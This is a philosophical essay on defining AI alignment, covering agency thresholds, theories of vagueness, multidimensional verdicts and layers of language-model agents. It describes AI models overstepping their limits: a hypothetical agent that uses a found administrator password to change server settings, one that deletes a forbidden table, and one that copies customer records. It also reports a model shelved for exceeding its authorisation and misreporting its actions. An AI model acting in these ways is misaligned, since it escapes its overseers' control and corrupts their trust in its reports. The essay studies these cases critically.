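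A system needs a lot of agency before we can *blame* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that many philosophers connect blameworthiness with liability to sanctions, and it is unfair to punish something that couldn't recognise a reason to behave differently. The bear doesn't meet this standard. It is doubtful that current coding agents do, so anyone assigning blame should start with the people who built and deployed them.

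To correct a system, we need to know what sort of correction would work. A technician fixes a faulty thermostat by replacing its sensor, and there is no further question about its aims. An engineer whose coding agent deletes the wrong table has to find out whether the agent needs better information or different aims. This question makes sense only if the system can use the same information for different aims, so that ability is the natural minimum when the purpose is correction.

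To certify a system, a regulator needs a threshold of agency that is the same for everyone and that inspectors can apply. Exempting every product below the threshold would be a mistake, because companies would then profit from describing their products as mere tools. It would be safer to require a certificate for anything that could do serious harm, and to judge products that don't seem to have aims by a behavioural standard.

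Similarly, in Carter's work on equality, what someone may take into account about a person's abilities depends on who is judging. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter, 2019) distinguishes a version of his theory that forbids only the state from looking into people's abilities from one that also places some limits on individuals. On either version, a tax office shouldn't consider how well you plan, but a friend who is thinking of starting a business with you may.

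One objection to making the threshold depend on purpose is that this tells us when a verdict is worth giving, while the original question was when a verdict is true. The objection is strong against the view that the threshold depends only on purpose, because whether a system can use information for different aims is a fact about the system, and it is the same whether an engineer or a lawyer is judging. The objection is weaker if "aligned" has several reasonable minimums, as "adult" does when the law sets different ages for driving and drinking. We can then choose between the minimums according to our purpose, and whether a system meets the one we choose is still a matter of fact.

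People may also pick whichever purpose suits them. A company that wants to avoid liability can insist on the standard for blame, say its agent falls short, and conclude that the agent wasn't misaligned. The engineer can accept that nobody should blame the agent and still point out that it kept working towards something she had forbidden. Changing the purpose raises or lowers the minimum degree of agency, but it doesn't bring the agent's aims closer to hers.

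## Theories of vagueness and borderline cases of an aligned system

Whatever minimum of agency we choose, some systems will neither clearly reach it nor clearly fall short of it. It is also unclear how closely a system's aims must match its principal's before we can call it aligned. A system can therefore be a borderline case in two ways, and philosophers of vagueness disagree about what is true of such cases.

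### Two chains of small steps

A sorites argument moves by small steps from a clear case to an absurd conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), it needs a series of cases ordered by whatever determines whether a word applies. Neighbouring cases differ only slightly, but the word applies at one end of the series and not at the other.

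To build a series for agency, we can improve the thermostat bit by bit, as Dennett did, but give each new device just one more use for what it knows about the house. After a thousand steps, the device can use this knowledge as flexibly as a human caretaker. Each device can do everything the previous one could, so we can put them in order without deciding how to weigh the dimensions of agency. The argument is then:

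1. The thermostat has no aims.
2. If one device in the chain has no aims, neither does the next.
3. Therefore, the last device has no aims.

The conclusion seems false, but the second premise is hard to deny, because nobody can point to the addition that gave the device aims. We can also run the argument backwards from the last device and conclude that the thermostat has aims.

A series for match starts with a coding agent that clearly has aims and 1,000 choices that matter equally to the engineer. Version 0 of the agent agrees with her on all of them, version 1 disagrees on one, and so on up to version 1,000, which disagrees on all of them. If one more disagreement never turns an aligned agent into a misaligned one, version 1,000 is aligned. This argument works only for the loose use of "aligned". In the strict sense, any shortfall counts as misalignment, so version 1 is already misaligned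 and the sharp boundary lies between versions 0 and 1.

Three systems show how a case can be borderline:

- It is unclear whether the robot vacuum cleaner has aims, but if it does, they match its owner's.
- The bookkeeper who pads her own expenses clearly has aims, but it is unclear whether they match her employer's closely enough for us to call her aligned.
- A *house controller* from the middle of the agency chain buys fuel and sometimes warns the owner about frozen pipes, so it is unclear whether it has aims. It also often chooses a warmer house when she would prefer a lower bill, so it is unclear whether any aims it has match hers closely enough.

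We know that the bookkeeper is either aligned or misaligned, but not which. If we decide the case against her, she is misaligned. The vacuum cleaner is a different kind of borderline case because we don't know whether it has aims. We know which verdict would be right if it did, but if we decide that it has none, it is neither aligned nor misaligned.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes *relative* borderline cases, which one method of inquiry can't settle but another might, from *absolute* ones, which no method could settle. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, for example, but she can calculate his body mass index. The coding agent that deleted the forbidden table may also be only a relative borderline case, because an engineer who can't tell from the logs what it was trying to do might find out by rerunning the job with a reminder.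 If she calls the case borderline too early, she may stop looking for an answer that exists. The controller is meant to be an absolute case, so we assume that we know everything about how it works and behaves.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't locate. On this view, the second premise of the argument about agency is false, because one device, perhaps the 412th, has aims while the one before it doesn't.

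Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how speakers use the word. Nobody can survey all of that use, and nobody knows how it determines the boundary. If you guessed the right device, you would be right by luck and still wouldn't know where the boundary is, because it would have been elsewhere if other speakers had used the word slightly differently.

Epistemicists would therefore hold that exactly one of three claims about the controller is true: it is aligned, it is misaligned, or it has no aims. No further test of the controller could tell us which, because our ignorance is about where the boundaries of our words lie.

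Epistemicism is counterintuitive, as even its defenders admit. It is especially hard to believe about "aligned", which researchers apply to AI systems in several competing senses. An epistemicist can reply that the boundary is still sharp, though unsettled usage makes it unstable. In that case, the controller could suddenly go from aligned to misaligned because people had started using the word differently.

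### Supervaluationism

Supervaluationists think vague words have no sharp boundaries because speakers have never settled exactly what those words mean. A vague word has many acceptable *sharpenings*, or ways to make it precise. On Kit Fine's 1975 version, a claim is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

Some sharpenings of "has aims" include the controller and others don't, so the claim that it has aims is neither true nor false. The same goes for the claims that it is aligned and that it is misaligned. But it is true that the controller is aligned, misaligned or without aims, because every sharpening puts it in one of those groups. The claim that it is both aligned and misaligned is false, because no sharpening puts it in both groups.

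It is true that the bookkeeper is either aligned or misaligned, although neither "she is aligned" nor "she is misaligned" is true. We can't say the same of the controller, because on some sharpenings it has no aims. The phrase "neither aligned nor misaligned" is therefore ambiguous. It can describe the thermostat, which has no aims, or the bookkeeper, who has aims and is one or the other, but is neither *clearly* aligned nor *clearly* misaligned.

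This view has an odd consequence for the agency chain. On every sharpening, some device is the first to have aims, so it is true that there is a first one. But which device is first varies between sharpenings, so it is not true of any particular device that it is the first. Supervaluationists reply that there would be a sharp boundary only if this were true of a particular device. Critics find it hard to understand how it can be true that some device is the first without being true of any particular one.

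### Contextualism

Contextualists think that the boundary of a vague word moves as people use it. Diana Raffman defended such a view in 1994. Suppose an evaluator judges the versions of the coding agent in order, starting with version 0, and switches from "aligned" to "misaligned" at version 70. On Raffman's account, the switch changes how the evaluator is disposed to use both words, so she would now also call version 69 and some earlier versions misaligned. She can't find the boundary between two neighbouring versions because it moves whenever she compares them. Stewart Shapiro combines a changing context with a form of supervaluationism.

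If contextualists are right, an evaluator's verdict on the controller may depend on which systems she has just judged. She might call it aligned after seeing 20 terrible controllers and misaligned after seeing 20 excellent ones, without making a mistake either time. A laboratory that wants comparable verdicts would have good reason to randomise the order in which evaluators see systems.

Critics object that the sorites argument involves no evaluator, so an account of how people's judgments shift may explain why we find the second premise convincing without telling us what is wrong with it. Raffman later proposed (2014) that a vague word has several permissible stopping places even within a single context. One evaluator may stop applying "aligned" at version 60 and another at version 70, and both use the word competently. This goes beyond the idea that different purposes call for different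 thresholds, because the two evaluators could have the same purpose.

### Degrees of truth

Another approach treats truth as a matter of degree, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose "the bookkeeper is aligned" is true to degree 0.5. Since she clearly has aims, she is misaligned to the extent that she isn't aligned, so "the bookkeeper is misaligned" is also true to degree 0.5.

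A popular version of the theory uses a *minimum rule*, on which "p and q" is exactly as true as the less true of its two parts. The rule gives

$$\text{"aligned and misaligned"} = \min(0.5,\, 0.5) = 0.5.$$

This looks wrong. However unclear her case is, she can't be both aligned and misaligned with the same employer on the same matters, so the claim should be completely false.

A defender of the rule could point out that people in a drizzle say it is and isn't raining, though they may only mean that neither is clearly true. In *Undead argument*, Smith (2017) replies at length to the objection that degree theories conflict with how people use such compound claims, and notes that others had already rebutted it several times. Smith's own theory combines degrees of truth with the supervaluationist idea that a word can have several acceptable interpretations, so he doesn't have to insist that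 0.5 is the only correct number.

Dorothy Edgington keeps the degrees but rejects the minimum rule. She calls the degrees *verities* and defines them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. As Decock and Douven (2017) explain, her solution to the sorites paradox assumes that verities follow the rules of probability. The verity of "p and q" is then the verity of p multiplied by the verity of q *given* p. Given that the bookkeeper is aligned, the verity of her being misaligned is 0, so

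$$\text{"aligned and misaligned"} = 0.5 \times 0 = 0.$$

A more general argument also supports Edgington's side. If "the system is aligned" and "the system is misaligned" are each true to degree 0.5, then "aligned and aligned" should be true to degree 0.5, since it only repeats the first claim, while "aligned and misaligned" should be true to degree 0. A rule based only on the degrees of the parts would give both conjunctions the same degree, so the right rule must also take account of how the parts are related.

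The two rules also give different results for the controller. Suppose it has aims to degree 0.5 and, given that it has aims, those aims match the owner's closely enough to degree 0.5.

| System | Has aims | Close enough match, given aims | "Aligned" | "Misaligned" | "Has no aims" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper (either rule) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vacuum cleaner (either rule) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
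| Controller (minimum rule) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Controller (Edgington) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

On Edgington's account, the last three columns always add up to 1, and the best description of the controller is that it has no aims. Under the minimum rule, none of the three descriptions is best. "Aligned" gets 0.5 for both the bookkeeper and the vacuum cleaner, so we can't tell from this number alone whether the doubt is about the match or about whether the system has aims.

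A supervaluationist can get numbers like Edgington's by counting sharpenings. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, defines a claim's degree of truth as the share of sharpenings on which it is true. The controller would then be aligned on a quarter of them.

It is less clear what makes any of these numbers correct. Decock and Douven suggest that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space, much as a shade of turquoise can be nearer to typical blue or typical green. With a word like "agent", we also have to decide which features matter and how to weigh them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this kind of vagueness from vagueness about where a threshold lies. So if two systems have different agency profiles, there may be no definite answer even to whether "has aims" is truer of one than of the other.

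### Degree of truth and degree of alignment

Version 500 of the coding agent agrees with the engineer on exactly half of the choices, so its degree of alignment is 0.5. The claim that it is half-aligned in this sense is true to degree 1, but the claim that it is aligned is true to degree 0, because nobody would call an agent aligned if it opposed its principal half the time.

To see how the two are related, suppose that "aligned" is completely false of agents that agree with the engineer on 90% of the choices or fewer, and completely true of those that agree on 98% or more. If its truth rises steadily in between, an agent that agrees on a share $m$ of the choices is aligned to degree

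$$t(m) = \frac{m - 0.90}{0.08} \qquad \text{for } 0.90 \le m \le 0.98.$$

Version 60 agrees on 94% of the choices, so "version 60 is aligned" is true to degree 0.5. A published score of 0.5 could therefore mean that a system agrees on half the choices, that "the system is aligned" is half true, or that the evaluators are 50% confident that it is aligned.

Degrees of truth fit the two-part view with a softened threshold better than they fit the proportional view. Edgington's calculation for the controller resembles the proportional formula $V = a \times m$, since both multiply a number about agency by a number about match. But the first number in Edgington's calculation is the verity of "it has aims", while $a$ is the system's amount of agency. If the sheepdog, the coding agent and the bookkeeper all clearly have aims, the verity is 1 for each of them, though they differ greatly in agency.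 Extra agency makes a difference only where it is unclear whether a system has aims at all.

### Higher-order vagueness

An evaluator cannot avoid the problem by adding a category for unclear cases, because it is also unclear where those cases begin, just as it is unclear when twilight begins. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. A report that sorts agents into "aligned", "borderline" and "misaligned" needs two boundaries instead of one, and each boundary will have its own unclear cases.

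Degree theorists face the same difficulty many times over, since they draw a line between claims that are true to degree 0.5 and claims that are very slightly truer. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist can reply that a polygon with a thousand sides is a good model of a circle, even though a single straight line is a poor one. The reply seems right if we treat the numbers as a useful approximation, but weaker if we think a claim can be true to exactly degree 0.5.

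Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Even if they are wrong, a "borderline" category can be useful, because a small misjudgment then moves an agent from "aligned" to "borderline" rather than straight to "misaligned". But someone still has to decide what to do with the borderline agents.

### Deciding in a borderline case

Often the best response to a borderline case is to ignore the word "aligned". The owner of the house controller can decide whether to keep it by looking at her bills and room temperatures. Once she knows how it behaves and why, knowing whether it counts as "aligned" wouldn't help her.

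The word "aligned" matters more when it appears in a promise, contract or rule. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) gives the example of a contract to install a water pipe "safely", where the vagueness of "safe" can make it unclear whether the installer kept her word. Similarly, if a company has promised to release only aligned coding agents, and its new agent clearly has aims but they are a borderline match for the intended ones, it may be unclear whether releasing the agent would break the promise.

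An epistemicist can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If a release is worth 30 to the company, breaking the promise is worth −100, and a release has a 50% chance of breaking it, the expected value of a release is 30 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, so the company should wait.

Williams's earlier paper shows why others can't simply do the same. In its example, a machine called the Cabinet alters people so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha, the person who went in. Alpha cares only about himself, and before he goes in, he can make an investment that will pay Omega.

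| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, he should invest, because investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40. But in the Cabinet, there is no hidden fact about whether Alpha survives to which he could assign a 50% probability. Investing is better on the sharpenings that make Alpha and Omega the same person, and refusing is better on the others. In a model Williams develops, Alpha should choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it.

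The 2017 paper leaves open which theory of vagueness is correct and works out the best advice under each. For one version of supervaluationism, Williams favours an account on which an option is permissible unless it is *determinately* wrong, meaning wrong on every sharpening. On this account, the company may either release its borderline agent or hold it back. A critic can't fault either choice without first taking a side on whether the agent is aligned, which the facts don't settle.

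But Williams holds that the company's choice is a judgment about what counts as aligned, and that the company has to decide similar cases the same way in future. Suppose it counts the agent as misaligned and pays $50,000 to cancel the launch. A week later, with nothing else changed, it counts the same agent as aligned and launches it. Whichever sharpening of "aligned" we use, the company would have done better to launch the agent the first time and keep the money.

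Sarah Moss denies that past choices have this authority. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, she objects to Williams's theory and argues that no basic rule of rationality concerns how a person's states at different times fit together. If she is right, the company needs a present reason to stick to last week's judgment. If it has published the judgment as a rule, its customers' current reliance on that rule could be such a reason.

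A company that has a clearly aligned agent available should release it instead of a borderline one. Williams makes this point with a promise to bring someone a blue object. If you can bring either a blue spoon or a bluish-green fork, you should obviously bring the spoon. He argues that philosophers who think borderline claims are neither true nor false have trouble explaining this, because their most workable rule permits bringing either. His own explanation is that judging the fork to be blue would be arbitrary, and the judgment could as easily have gone the other way, so a conscientious person avoids having to make it. But if every other option clearly breaks the promise, it is better to bring the fork.

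On a degree theorist's simpler explanation, we should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. But this advice can depend heavily on the exact numbers. Williams imagines a bird that values blue objects and can make either one blue object or two borderline blue ones. If each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the two together are worth 1.2 and the bird should make them. If each is blue to degree 0.4, they are worth only 0.8 and the bird should make the single blue one. A company choosing between one clearly aligned agent and two borderline ones would need similarly precise numbers, and probably no one could supply them.

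### Stipulating a cutoff

When a company has to make many such decisions, it can replace the vague word with a precise rule. For example, an agent might pass if it follows its instructions in at least 990 of 1,000 specified test jobs and never deletes data it was told to leave alone.

Writing such a rule doesn't reveal where alignment begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness notes that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. If she says she is using the word that way for a special purpose, she doesn't have to defend eighteen as the point where childhood really ends. Similarly, a company should call its rule a release standard, not a discovery about the meaning of "aligned".

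The entry suggests judging stipulations by how simple and fruitful they are and how far they preserve existing usage. A cutoff among the borderline cases preserves more existing usage than one that reclassifies clear cases. If Raffman is right that a vague word has several permissible stopping places, a company that picks one of them chooses arbitrarily but doesn't make a mistake.

The costs of error can narrow the choice. In machine learning, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, the threshold at which a classifier assigns a label depends partly on such costs. Suppose that passing a bad agent costs nine times as much as failing a good one, and that a test gives a probability $p$ that an agent is good. Passing it has the lower expected cost when

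$$9(1-p) < p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.9.$$

This calculation applies to agents that are definitely good or bad when we don't know which. It still gives a reason to set the cutoff towards the strict end of the borderline region when a bad release would be much worse than a delay. Williams mentions a related idea, that if it is wrong to bring something about, it may also be wrong to bring about a borderline case of it. A company that accepted this would release only clearly aligned agents, but it would still need a numerical cutoff because "clearly aligned" has borderline cases too.

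The wording of the rule also matters. Taken literally, "release only aligned systems" would ban thermostats, since they aren't aligned with anyone, while "release no misaligned systems" would allow them.

A precise cutoff gives developers a reason to aim just above it, so the company should choose its test jobs independently of the developers. It should also publish each agent's score along with the pass or fail result, because an agent that failed 11 jobs is barely different from one that failed 10.

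## Verdicts tied to single dimensions of agency

An agent that fails a release standard may have pursued the wrong goal, ignored its permissions or caused damage while pursuing its goal. These faults need different repairs, and an engineer can't tell from the verdict "misaligned" which one occurred. We could instead give a separate verdict for each dimension of agency.

Researchers have already divided alignment in other ways. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) object that developers mostly give a model one set of values for every user and occasion. They classify alignment by what a model has to learn (knowledge, skills or behaviours), whether that learning applies generally or only in a certain context, and whether it is for one person, a small group, a community or everyone. Their scheme sorts the work of aligning a model, whereas dividing alignment by dimensions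 of agency would sort the ways a system can go right or wrong.

### Five questions

Each of Dung's five dimensions raises its own question. For goals, the question is whether the system pursues the right ones. The boat-racing program did not, because it went after points instead of the finish line.

For autonomy, we can ask whether the system stays within its authority. Varshney and colleagues mention an organisation that requires a manager's approval before anyone books air tickets. An assistant that books the right flight without that approval has a good goal but exceeds its authority. High autonomy isn't a failure in itself, since a bookkeeper with full control of the accounts may never exceed her authority. A clerk whose only job is to open the post might still exceed that authority by forging a cheque.

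For efficacy, we ask whether the system's side effects are acceptable. A coding agent might run so many tests that the company's website slows down for customers. For planning, we ask whether the intermediate steps are acceptable. The agent might copy customers' records to an outside service to test its code on them. The copying is a step in its plan, while the slowdown is a side effect, and an engineer can tell them apart by intervening. If she blocks the copying, the agent has to find another way to test its code, but if she prevents the slowdown, it carries on as before.

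Finally, we can ask whether a system that acts well does so for the right reasons. A bookkeeper might keep honest accounts only because an auditor comes every spring. Her employer, though satisfied with the accounts, would still want to know this, because she might start stealing if the audits stopped. Whether a coding agent can act for reasons in Dung's sense is disputed, so the question may have no answer for such an agent.

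The questions overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than X alone. If the engineer's goal is to get working code without having records copied or the website slowed, an agent that copies the records doesn't fully share her goal, and the first question already covers the failure. So we can describe the same behaviour with one verdict or several. Separate verdicts are more useful to someone repairing the agent, but they don't show that there are five kinds of alignment.

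### Whether an amount can match anyone's wishes

The main objection to separate verdicts is that some dimensions of agency are only amounts, which can't be aligned or misaligned. Efficacy, for example, is how much change a system can cause. A goal can match or conflict with what the owner wants because it is directed at something, such as a clean floor. Boddy and Joseph compare their control for agency to a volume dial, which also sets only an amount.

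One can reply that the verdict concerns how a system uses the capacity. A driver can use a car's horsepower to break the speed limit, even though horsepower itself can't be dishonest. For each dimension, we can separate the amount, which has no content, from something that has content.

| Dimension | The amount | What can match or conflict with a principal's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | How strongly the system pursues them | What the goals are |
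| Autonomy | How much it does without outside control | Which decisions it makes alone |
| Efficacy | How much it can change | Which changes it makes |
| Planning | How far ahead it plans | Which steps it chooses |
| Reasons | How well it can reflect on them | What the reasons are |

The reply is hardly necessary for goals and reasons, because they already have content. It works well for planning, because the principal can accept or reject each step of a plan. It also works for autonomy if someone has said which decisions the system may make alone. Otherwise, we can only guess what the principal would have allowed.

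The reply is weakest for efficacy. Under a behavioural definition of alignment, a bad side effect counts against the system whatever caused it. Under a motivational definition, the verdict depends on whether the agent could tell that its tests would slow the website. If it couldn't, the slowdown was an accident. If it knew and carried on, it cared too little about the customers, which is a fault in its aims. Efficacy doesn't get a separate motivational verdict in either case.

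Principals can also have preferences about how much agency a system has. Boddy and Joseph want regulators to limit agency in particular industries and set an absolute ceiling for all systems, which they compare to emission standards. A hospital might similarly want an assistant that never acts without approval. An assistant with more autonomy than that would be unsuitable, but it would not be misaligned for that reason, because the mistake would lie with whoever chose it.

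The amount of each capacity a system has helps determine which questions we can ask about it. A system that can't plan has no intermediate steps to judge, and one that can't act for reasons can't act for the wrong ones. This extends the two-part view to single dimensions. A system needs some of a capacity before we can judge how it uses that capacity, but having more doesn't make the use better or worse.

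### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the engineer asks a coding agent to repair a checkout page that rejects valid cards. The agent has permission to edit the code but not the live server's settings. It discovers that the fault is in one of those settings, finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to change the setting. Customers can pay again and nothing else breaks. The agent then tells the engineer exactly what it did.

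The system pursued the right goal and caused no harmful side effects, but it exceeded its authority and took a bad intermediate step by using someone else's password. We don't know its reasons. Its truthful report is clearly to its credit but doesn't fit any of the five dimensions. Honesty matters even when it isn't part of a plan, although a lie could count as a bad step in a plan to avoid correction. The dimensions of agency therefore don't cover every respect in which a system can be aligned.

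The table uses invented scores from 0 to 1 to compare this agent, A, with agent B, which is mediocre in every respect. It leaves out reasons.

| Respect | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 0.7 |
| Authority | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Side effects | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Intermediate steps | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reporting | 1 | 0.7 |
| **Weakest link** | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Equal average** | 0.72 | 0.7 |

Under a *weakest-link* rule, each agent's overall score is its lowest score, so B ranks as better aligned. An equally weighted average puts A slightly ahead. If we don't combine the scores, neither agent ranks above the other, because each scores higher in some respects.

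As with agency profiles, the average depends on the weights and on how we divide the list. Equal weighting gives authority 20% of the total. If we raise that to more than about 23% and split the rest equally among the other four respects, A's average falls below B's. If we instead split authority into using passwords and changing settings, and A scores 0.2 on each, A's equally weighted average drops to 0.63.

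Splitting a respect in this way doesn't affect the weakest link. The weakest-link rule also works better when information is missing. Under it, agent A's score can't rise above 0.2 whatever its reasons turn out to be, whereas its average over all six respects could be anything from 0.6 to 0.77. But the weakest-link score doesn't reflect anything else the agent does. An agent that scored 0.2 in every respect would get the same result as A, though any engineer would prefer A.

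Both rules assume that we can put the respects on a common scale. Suppose that we can only rank agents in each respect, and that three agents rank as follows, from best to worst:

- Goals: A, B, C
- Authority: B, C, A
- Reporting: C, A, B

Suppose agent A beats B in two respects out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. If the majority of respects decides, no agent is best, because each loses to another. Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about voting, which also applies here. Suppose a rule uses only the agents' rankings in each respect and always produces a consistent overall ranking. Suppose it also puts one agent above another if it is higher in every respect, and compares any two agents without regard to a third. With three or more agents, a single respect must then override all the others.

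In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply results from the theory of voting to words like "healthy", treating the different respects in which someone can be healthy as the voters. They think several ways of combining these respects are often acceptable in the same context, which makes comparisons vague. Suppose Bill has strong muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, while Suzy's joints are somewhat worse than his. If we imagine Suzy's heart getting gradually better, there seems to be no exact point at which she becomes at least as healthy as Bill. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to say that one of the two is always at least as healthy as the other, though it can be indeterminate which.

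If "better aligned" works the same way, it may be indeterminate whether A or B is better aligned, even if we agree on all their scores. This differs from saying that they are unranked, but the practical advice is similar. An evaluator who ranks one above the other has chosen a rule for comparing them and should state that rule.

*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses the further difficulty that different dimensions may allow different kinds of measurement. We can count how often an agent exceeds its authority, but may only be able to rank its intermediate steps from better to worse. The paper draws on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that some plausible constraints on combining different kinds of scale are inconsistent.

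A company can avoid much of this trouble by setting a separate pass mark for each respect and releasing only agents that pass them all. This is a weakest-link rule without a common scale. Someone still has to choose the pass marks, and the rule doesn't rank agents that fail.

### "Healthy", "sick" and "aligned"

We can also ask which rule the word "aligned" already implies. Sassoon, in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, argues that someone is healthy, strictly speaking, only if they are healthy in every respect, while a single illness is enough to make them sick. "Clean" and "dirty" work the same way. She explains that "sick" means "not healthy", and someone who is not healthy in every respect is unhealthy in at least one.

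Sassoon tested this with phrases that introduce an exception. We can say that everyone is dancing except Bill, but not that someone is dancing except Bill, so "except" fits claims about *all* of something. Participants rated how natural sentences sounded from 1 to 7, giving sentences like "Healthy except for high blood pressure" an average of 5.6 and ones like "Sick except for normal blood pressure" an average of 2.2. Across 18 pairs of opposites, the positive word usually behaved more like "healthy" and the negative one more like "sick", though "similar" and "excellent" didn't fit this pattern.

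Nobody seems to have run this test on "aligned". "The agent is aligned except that it ignores its permissions" sounds natural, while "the agent is misaligned except that it reports truthfully" sounds a little odd. "Perfectly aligned" also sounds fine, and Sassoon found that words that pair well with "perfectly" tend to require success in every respect. This suggests that "aligned", like "healthy", requires success in every respect, while one failure is enough for "misaligned", as it is for "sick". If so, agents A and B are both misaligned, strictly speaking.

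People don't always speak strictly. In a second study, Sassoon described Dan, who has the best possible results on two medical tests but an abnormal result on a third, and Sam, who is only just within the normal range on all three. Of the participants who had to justify their answers, 94% called Sam healthy and 64% said that Dan wasn't. Only 18% called Dan healthier than Sam, although they had been told that Dan had the higher average. Among those who didn't have to justify their answers, only 48% denied that Dan was healthy, though this difference could be due to chance.

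The type of illness made a clearer difference. When the tests were for pneumonia, flu and chickenpox, 69% said Dan wasn't healthy, compared with 43% for blood pressure, cholesterol and sugar. Many people would evidently call someone healthy who was healthy in *most* respects. Readers of a report that calls an agent "aligned" may likewise disagree about whether the word allows an exception, so the report should specify whether it does.

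A thermostat is neither aligned nor misaligned, so we have to restrict the rule to systems with aims, and to the respects in which we can judge them. More sophisticated agents then have more ways to fall short. If a system had an independent 90% chance of success in each respect, it would succeed in both of two respects 81% of the time, but in all of five only 59% of the time. Greater agency could therefore make strict alignment harder to achieve, even if it didn't make the system worse in any one respect.

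### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, largely because the model did badly in two of these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in telling users what work it had done. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose its actions, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor.

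NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that, according to Jain, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. OpenAI still cancelled the release. That fits a rule that sets a pass mark for each respect, but it also fits an average that gives a lot of weight to authority and honest reporting. We can't tell from one decision which rule OpenAI used, if any.

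The improvement and the failure may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could keep pursuing a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Pushing through obstacles is close to what Boddy and Joseph call goal persistence, so the model seems to have gained agency on one dimension while getting worse at respecting its limits. A single alignment score could have hidden this, because an agent that gives up less often also serves its users better in one way.

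### Separate safeguards

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat the dimensions separately, but they propose safeguards for each rather than verdicts. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Basic controls may be enough for an agent confined to a simulation, but one that acts on the physical world needs a full assessment of the harm it could do. An agent's generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough or regulators need rules that apply across several.

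These safeguards depend on how much of each capacity a system has, so the objection about amounts doesn't apply to them. A highly autonomous agent needs monitoring even if it has never exceeded its authority, just as a bank audits honest cashiers. The verdicts are more useful after a failure, when someone has to decide what to repair. For agent A, the engineer should remove the password from the old file and find out why the agent was willing to use it.

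Goal complexity connects the two approaches because it affects how hard it is to reach a verdict. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that evaluators can check a document-summarising program by comparing its summaries with ones people wrote. An agent that balances many subgoals over a long job may do things people can't easily evaluate, so its evaluators may have to break the assessment into layers or examine the model's internal workings.

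Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also recommend reassessing agents regularly, since new tools or a new setting can change an agent's profile. The verdicts should be reassessed too. An agent may have an excellent record on side effects only because it has never had access to anything it could damage.

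## Where a verdict attaches in an agent built on a language model

An engineer who gives a coding agent a new password can enable it to do damage that it couldn't do before, although the language model inside it hasn't changed. If the agent misbehaves, we could blame the model, the character the model plays, that particular job, the agent as a whole or the product the engineer's company bought. These have different amounts of agency, so if an alignment verdict requires a minimum amount, it may apply to only some of them.

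### Five layers

The *weights* are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts in training. They are stored in a file that does nothing until a computer uses it to predict text. The *persona* is the character that tends to appear in that text, such as a helpful assistant. *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, so a model that shows one trait of a persona will probably show the others. A *conversation* is one exchange with that character. The *agent* adds a scaffold, and the *product* adds permissions, approval rules and monitoring.

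The table places each layer on four of Dung's dimensions.

| Layer | Goals | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a file | None | None | None | None |
| Persona | Typical ones, if any | Depends on where it runs | Depends on where it runs | Depends on where it runs |
| Conversation | Those the character shows | None, since it waits for each message | Only through its reader | Within the exchange |
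| Agent | A task kept in its notes | High between the user's messages | Whatever its tools can do | Long plans that it can revise |
| Product | Those of the agent | Limited by approval rules | Limited by permissions | As for the agent |

Suppose the engineer asks for a repair to a failing program. A simple scaffold works like this:

1. It sends the model her request, a list of tools and any saved notes.
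2. The model writes a command, such as one that opens a file.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. It sends the longer text back to the model and repeats these steps until the model writes that the job is finished.

In a chat, the model would stop after writing the command, and the engineer would decide whether to run it. The loop raises autonomy by supplying the next prompt without her and raises efficacy by running the commands, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

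If the model's character would lead it to cut corners with or without the agent loop, the loop changes how much the model can act on its aims, but not how badly those aims match the engineer's.

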